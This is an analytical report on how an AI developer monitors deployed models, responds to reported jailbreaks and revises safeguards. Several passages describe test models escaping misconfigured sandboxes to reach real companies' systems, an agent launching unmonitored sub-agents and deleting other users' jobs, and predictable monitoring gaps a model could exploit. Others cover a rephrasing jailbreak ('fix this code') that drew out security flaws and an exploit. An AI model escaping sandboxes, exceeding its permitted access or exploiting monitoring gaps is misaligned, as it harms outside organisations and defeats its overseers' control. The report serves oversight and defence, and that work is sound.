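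Both figures are correct, but each would be misleading if applied to the other product. The interface figure makes claude.ai look about 11 times worse than it is, and the claude.ai figure leaves out most of the failures that a developer using the bare interface would see. Other companies' products get different results because those companies write their own instructions. An attacker can choose the weakest route, so the interface figure is the better guide to what a determined person could get, while the claude.ai figure is closer to what app users experience.

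The same problem arises when developers test an earlier version or an older model, as Anthropic did in its red teaming of Mythos 5.1 and its largest bug bounty for Fable 5's safeguards. Developers often have to do this because the final version may exist for only a few days before release. Repeating a small part of each test on the final version would show whether the earlier results still apply, as Anthropic's check of the final Mythos 5.1 did for biology.

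### Which errors developers correct for

Developers correct for refusals more thoroughly than for any other difference between laboratory tests and real use. They test the model without safeguards and then test the safeguards separately. Together, these tests still leave gaps, because neither has to include a company's security team or a user who works with several models.

Testers correct for limited effort by allowing more attempts, more time and better tools. AISI also plots how far each model gets against the number of tokens it has used, up to 100 million. The plot shows whether the model was still making progress when the budget ran out, which a single score would not. If it was, the score is a minimum, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens could expect to do better.

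Developers usually respond to the gap between written tests and real laboratory work by being cautious. Anthropic assumes that its best models can help with known weapons, although the one large trial of novices found only a modest and uncertain benefit from mid-2025 models. That assumption is defensible given how much models have improved, but a new trial could show whether it still leads to unnecessary restrictions on legitimate users.

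AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real attacks. Its harder cyber ranges have better defences than the early ones, but still have no one responding to an attack. Leaving out defenders tends to overstate the danger a model poses, so it is one of the safer errors to tolerate for now.

Developers have made less progress with models that recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic measures how often this happens but has not published a good estimate of its effect, and no safety margin can make up for an error of unknown size and direction. Projects that combine several models or last for weeks are also hard to reproduce before release, so developers depend largely on monitoring how people use the model afterwards.

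## Monitoring after release and the traffic it missed

A live classifier has to decide within moments whether to block a request. Offline monitoring runs after the user has received the response, so the developer can use a slower, stronger model, read the whole conversation, and compare it with the account's earlier activity. Monitoring can't block that response, but it can still stop a project that needs many more and reveal what the live classifiers missed.

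### From stored traffic to a banned account

The developer decides which traffic to keep and how much of it to search, and an automated monitor then flags suspicious conversations. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. For each one, Claude names the type of harm, records whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score. Staff need the score because even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more flags than they could read.

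A developer can also look for patterns without having staff read individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaves out names and other identifying details, and groups similar summaries together. The groups can reveal a probable scam that would be hard to spot from one conversation, such as 4,000 nearly identical requests for a dating profile from 30 accounts. Staff need to read the conversations only when a group looks suspicious.

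Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account of its enforcement, describes thresholds for rule-breaking that trigger automatic action or a review. Staff audit the automated systems and decide the difficult cases. Depending on what they find, a developer can warn the user, ban the account or report the activity to the authorities.

The most detailed public description of a monitoring system is of one that covers Anthropic's staff, not its customers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the description from the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The monitors cover most internal users, but each checks a very different share of the traffic.

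| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompts and responses from common coding agents, where the model might do something consequential | 25%, by a newer monitor |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

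Sampling works well for behaviour that happens often. If a model takes 100 harmful actions, a 5% sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, while a 0.2% sample has an 18% chance. For a single harmful action, the chances are 5% and 0.2%.

A second stage filters the flags and summarises the most worrying ones for researchers, who read about 50 cases a week. In Anthropic's tests, this stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Suppose the first stage produces 10,000 flags, of which 20 are real, and the second stage loses half of the real ones. About 64 flags remain, including 10 real ones. Researchers could read these in a little over a week, whereas reading all 10,000 would take them 200 weeks.

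Whether that is a good trade depends on which real cases the filter loses. Mowshowitz is fairly relaxed about random losses, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still get caught. He worries more about predictable losses, which a model could learn to exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable it. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, their answers did not include these.

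In one case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents that could act without asking permission. Staff noticed only because the first agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

### Misuse that appears only across many requests

Some misuse looks harmless until someone puts the requests together. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to ask each of a series of questions. Each question a user asks doubles the odds that the user is an attacker. The chance is about one in 5,000 after one question, about 9% after ten, and about 99% after 20.

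This calculation treats every question as separate evidence. A penetration tester might have a good reason to ask all 20, so a person should read the conversation before banning anyone. Nobody can do the calculation without the earlier requests.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it therefore began requiring that all traffic on Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It said the data would help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

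Many businesses had relied on arrangements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use. Anthropic's promises about how it would treat the data did little to help firms that could not let Anthropic store it.

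Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement for these customers, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It combines automated monitoring with the option of keeping the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had worked on the new system with more than 100 customers, and that the 30-day period would probably remain.

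Customer-held storage seems a reasonable compromise, because a bank's legal problem is usually with who holds the data rather than with automated checks. It may be weaker against an attacker who spreads work over several customers' accounts, since no single customer's records would show the whole pattern. Anthropic has published few technical details, so it is unclear how the system would connect such cases. The temporary exemption is a bigger concern, because Anthropic can't search traffic it never stored.

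Thirty days of retention is also short for some threats. If a weapons project lasted eight weeks, Anthropic would have deleted the early requests by the end, unless something had already led it to keep them.

### What monitoring has found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation.

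One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its methods and choice of targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to detect an attacker's tools, but this kind of automation could remove most of that time.

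Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attacker started with a single stolen access token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

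In the same set of cases, an attacker used a stolen AI access key against other organisations for roughly three weeks. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so checking the customer's identity would not have prevented the misuse, and banning the account would have punished a victim. Monitoring has to detect changes in an account's behaviour, which again requires a record of what the account did before.

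PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case, according to the broadcaster WDBO, someone asked Claude to help with work on making a virus more harmful.

The range of attackers has widened quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which Claude did most of the work of trying to break into about 30 organisations. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals and politically motivated hackers running similar operations, some of them using publicly available agent software. Its investigators now think the sophistication of an attack is weak evidence of who is behind it.

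Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common misuse is. They also don't show how much misuse Anthropic missed. Anthropic disrupted each operation, but some of the harm had already happened. One group had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in these investigations. That fits its claim that the safeguards make these models much less useful to attackers. But Fable was public for less than three months of the period, and attackers had less reason to struggle with it while the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models were good enough. Falling back to an Opus model also offers limited protection, because attackers in these cases did serious damage with models of that class.

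### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Monitoring can also fail because some traffic never reaches it. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August risk report.

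The cause was a software setting. Traffic from the platforms carried a marker, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging. Without logging, flagged exchanges never reached anyone who could review them. The mistake therefore disabled live blocking and later review, which were supposed to back each other up.

Vendors outside Anthropic vetted the workers. Anthropic says the checks at many vendors could not have stopped even the attackers covered by CB-1, its threshold for people with basic technical training. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red teamer.

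Getting hired might have been much easier than beating the classifiers. The four people who fully beat them in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge each took at least 33 hours. Testers' attacks on the classifiers provided no evidence about the hiring route.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

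- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably had not increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

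The search is good evidence that nobody openly used the platforms to work on a weapon. It is weaker evidence that nobody did so while hiding their purpose, because Sonnet 5 searched the human side of the conversations and could flag only what it recognised. Short conversations don't rule out a longer project either, because the workers averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and a patient attacker could have spread the work over many conversations.

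Anthropic concluded that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems right. The gap averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the classifiers had checked should have exposed it within days. This comparison would show whether a classifier was running, though not how well it worked.

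The gap also led Anthropic to raise an earlier risk rating. Its first risk report, in February 2026, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report listed the classifiers among the protections and did not consider the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low rather than very low. The models had not changed, but the protections covered less of the traffic than Anthropic had believed.

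### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a separate incident in which some contractors working for its data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an access key. They used the key to run models unrelated to their assigned work.

The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biology requests, at a time when Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get the model's weights (the numbers that would have let them run their own copy) or reach customer data or Anthropic's core networks.

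Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for biological weapons, and thinks distillation was the more likely danger. Anthropic's fast response limited the harm only after the tip arrived. For weeks before that, its monitoring had not alerted it to a group using one of its most restricted models without permission.

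### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a model's capabilities also means using it, often with safeguards reduced. Anthropic's outside cyber testers work with some of its most capable models, without the classifiers that protect the public. Their tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and they may run each test thousands of times, which makes rare behaviour more likely to appear.

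On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a configuration error had let models under test reach real companies' systems. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, so the rate was about one incident per 47,000 runs. A trial of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have included none.

The office of US Representative Greg Casar asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could confirm that these were the only incidents (Office of Rep. Casar). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports another, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January and Anthropic did not discover it until August. All four incidents happened in test environments built by the same outside partner.

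Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, since a 5% sample of the runs would have had only about a 14% chance of including any of the three July cases.

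Anthropic could find the January incident so late because it still had the transcripts. The same was true of the human feedback platforms. If a similar problem affected customers' use of Fable, Anthropic would usually have deleted the evidence after 30 days, well before a search seven months later.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and then resumed them under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

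- Run tests in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default, and check the settings before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is broken.
- State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.
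- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end the run if it goes outside the permitted scope.

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has set up the network incorrectly. If the model is instead told "You do not have internet access", the same error makes that statement false, and a model that believes it may treat a real company's website as part of the simulation. This seems to have contributed to the incidents disclosed in July.

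For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited, though none of these cases compromised anything outside.

The new practices do not cover people using Fable with its safeguards on. Anthropic was still preparing similar guidance for organisations with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. Those organisations need it for much the same reason as testers do, since a customer who passes every identity check can still give an agent a badly configured environment.

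### The misalignment rating

The testing incidents also led Anthropic to reconsider the risk from misalignment, meaning harmful things a model does on its own initiative instead of at a user's request. In August the company raised its estimate of this risk in high-stakes situations from very low to low, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The rating covers use inside Anthropic, including use of Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic has no plans to release.

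Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and that it made the change because it had become less certain. According to a review that Mythos 5 wrote at Anthropic's request, using internal documents and messages, senior staff argued on both sides. The review also criticised one section of the risk report as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair.

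The higher rating is easier to defend than the old one. Part of Anthropic's case for a low risk is that it would probably notice a model behaving dangerously and stop it, but the company took seven months to notice what Opus 4.6 had done in January. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection and leans towards a rating of medium. He also notes that the categories don't seem strictly defined, so it is hard to say how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

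Outside review of the rating has been limited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an external review of the risk reports but had not asked for one for the August report. METR did review the misalignment section, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review but did neither. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can check its reasoning, but they are unlikely to find traffic the company forgot to monitor.

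## Responding to a reported bypass after release

Outsiders also find ways past a model's safeguards, and some report these to the developer. The developer then has to decide how serious the report is, whether to keep the model running, and how to fix the weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one such report was, and as a result nobody could use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

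### How one report took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model's safeguards. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the tests. Katie Moussouris, who wrote it, runs a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and Anthropic had asked her to read Amazon's paper. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

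A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the patches also showed where the flaws were. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

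Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, and did not explain the threat.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban applied even inside the United States, because US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends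 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman add that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

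### What the bypass unlocked

A bypass matters only if it gives people an ability they didn't already have. Anthropic therefore tested whether other models could find the flaws Amazon had reported. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found them. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but are blocked as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing exploits for one type of flaw. With a universal jailbreak, the same trick might work for ransomware, break-ins and hiding from antivirus software.

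Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then. That seems slightly inconsistent with the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking, unless weaker models would have given similar answers.

The government gave a broader reason for its order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem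 or pausing access.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government's position has some merit. A gap in Fable's safeguards could give access to much more of Mythos's ability than the first person to find it demonstrates. Anthropic's comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were relatively simple. If asked to "fix" harder code, Fable might have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test on harder code, which would have been the most direct way to settle the question.

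The government needed evidence that the technique unlocked something dangerous, but Amazon's report does not seem to have provided it. Moussouris saw the requests as ordinary defensive work and argued that Anthropic could not block them without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter opposing the controls and arguing that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Kahn also points out that attackers could use the same process to spot flaws.

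These independent views have limits. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, and no other outside expert appeared to have read the paper. The letter is therefore better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what this bypass could do.

Export-control experts raised a separate legal objection, telling Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. Customers use Fable remotely and never receive a copy. Kessler confirmed that other government departments had not reviewed the order beforehand, and said the law did not require them to. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick that called the order a significant new use of export-control powers.

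During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can meet that standard. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof does not address how hard the remaining bypasses are to find or how much harm they can do, and developers can influence both.

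### The replacement classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says any information that gets through in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the Center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

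The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of what a differently worded request would achieve. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, could also find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers got from Fable, so the new classifier barely hinders an attacker who wants those flaws. The classifier is useful mainly if the same technique would have worked on harder code, where Fable is better than Opus.

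Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Programmers ask models to fix code so often that even a small increase would disrupt a lot of work. If they send a million harmless coding requests a day, flagging another 0.5% would interrupt 5,000 of them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users were complaining about tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

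Moussouris's prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders seems to have been right. Anthropic probably had little choice, because the government controlled when Fable could return. But as a response to the risk in the report, the new classifier looks like a poor trade.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

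| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

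The scores for capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, and those for ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Adding the four scores gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Amazon's technique would probably get that rating. Almost anyone could think of typing "fix this code", so it would score highly for discoverability, but by Anthropic's comparison it added nothing to what other models could do. To argue for a higher level, the government would have had to show that the comparison was wrong, which would have been a more useful argument than the one the two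 sides had in June.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others, or if it has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

Adding scores can put jailbreaks that differ in danger at the same level, and the power to raise a level makes up for this. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, while another scores 1 on each of the four axes. Both total 4 and start at the same level, but the first gives expert-level help to the one person who has it, which could be far more dangerous in the wrong hands. The minimum level also stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing total, but the developer can still choose low scores for the individual axes, and scoring those involves most of the judgment.

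Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same output today would give zero capability gain and a rating of CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

In two other examples from the draft, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a standard database attack, like those in tutorials, rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

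Because the scale measures only what one jailbreak adds to existing tools, ratings could fall across the industry while attackers become more capable overall. If one developer released a strong model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models would be rated less severe. The scale is reasonable for deciding which bypass to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of public safety.

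### Criticism and adoption of the scale

Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid start but objects that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Security teams have had the same problem for years with CVSS severity scores, which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its patching rules for federal agencies on CVSS scores.

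A developer can't know how every customer has set up its model, so customers would have to add that context themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most never did with CVSS.

The author also asks who should own the scale, since the companies drafting it make the models it rates, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of the scoring project, but the concern is fair, because a developer that boasts about its safeguards has an obvious reason to rate jailbreaks low.

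The idea has spread since July. Anthropic used its scale in September to assess Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one company's draft. The proposal doesn't resolve the question of ownership, because the Forum is an association of the companies being rated.

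### Where reports go

Anthropic plans to base its response time on a jailbreak's severity. For the worst jailbreaks, it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. That is a very high bar, because much of the harm would already be done. In June, it also announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

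All of this depends on people reporting the bypasses they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compared the developers' reporting arrangements in August. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these developers.

| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; finders may publish once they have agreed the timing |
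| Anthropic, weapons | Bug bounty for accepted participants | Confidential, even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bug bounty for accepted participants | All prompts and findings confidential |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No stated process |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its programme | None |

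Confidentiality agreements give a developer time to fix a jailbreak before criminals learn of it. But many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and it is unclear whether a finder who has signed such an agreement may warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

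People who don't join a bounty have had even fewer options. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Anthropic does offer such people an option, a form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

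Developers can fix individual jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable's classifier in under three weeks. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which may be true of making a model robust in general but not of every individual fix.

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house. It would grade each report against a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and publish how long fixes take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to engage with it.

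A clearing house would need excellent security because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks. Amazon could have sent its report to one instead of to Anthropic, which had a reason to play it down, or to the White House, which had no agreed way to judge it.

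## Using deployment records to revise tests and controls

Outsiders report individual weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A developer's own records cover far more conversations. They show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, and they also show some of the misuse that the safeguards miss. Developers use these records to rewrite rules, retrain classifiers and build tests for the next model.

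### From a conversation to a revision

The developer samples real traffic and either removes names and other identifying details or has a model report only totals. A person or a model then labels each conversation according to the rules, for example as prohibited, dual-use or benign, and the developer compares the labels with what the safeguards did.

When deployment records disagree with test results, the right fix depends on the cause. If a classifier blocked a request that the rules allow, it needs more training or a different cut-off. If the classifier followed the rules but blocked harmless work, the rules need rewriting. If the problem didn't show up before release, the developer should add similar conversations to its tests.

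Wrongful blocks are much easier to find than missed misuse. Suppose the safeguards block 2,000 requests out of a million and miss ten harmful ones. Reading 200 of the blocked requests gives a reasonable estimate of how many were legitimate. But a random sample of 1,000 unblocked requests has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. It therefore makes sense to measure false positives on real traffic and recall on a separate collection of harmful examples.

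### The biology revision

For its August 2026 update to Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then wrote new training data based on the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks (rerouted requests) fell by about 85% across its products compared with the launch version.

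Users could now get Fable's help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work. Dual-use requests still went to an Opus model, but by then it was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the remaining fallbacks were probably less of a drawback for users.

The 85% reduction came partly from a more accurate classifier and partly from permitting more requests, but Anthropic does not say how much each contributed. At launch, the company deliberately blocked requests it considered almost certainly harmless, so some of the reduction came from narrowing that safety margin. It also says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would have made a narrower margin safer.

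One way to separate the two effects is to compare recall, the share of dangerous requests each classifier catches. In an invented example, the old classifier caught 99% of dangerous requests and blocked 60% of harmless biology questions. If the new one still catches 99% and blocks only 9% of the harmless questions, it is better at telling them apart. If it catches 95%, some of the improvement came from letting through five times as many dangerous requests.

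Anthropic published no recall figures from before or after the change. It says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research biology, but that could be true whether or not recall fell. Anthropic announced no change to Fable 5's separate classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which is some reassurance about the worst requests but less about dual-use research.

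The 85% reduction also applies mainly to non-specialists. In September, Anthropic described it as applying to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, so a student would probably notice a large difference, while a virologist might notice almost none.

### The cybersecurity revision

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic used traffic from real users to measure how often its cyber safeguards blocked defensive work. Its monitoring probes had picked up searches for software flaws, which a language model graded using a method that protects users' privacy. Anthropic separated searches of source code, which Fable 5.1 allows, from searches of compiled programs, which it blocks. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the source-code searches than Fable 5 did, and about as many as Opus 5.

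Anthropic also sampled general cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Opus traffic is useful for this test because those models had weaker safeguards, so their users had less reason to avoid certain words or subjects. But people who choose Fable may bring harder problems than Opus users do.

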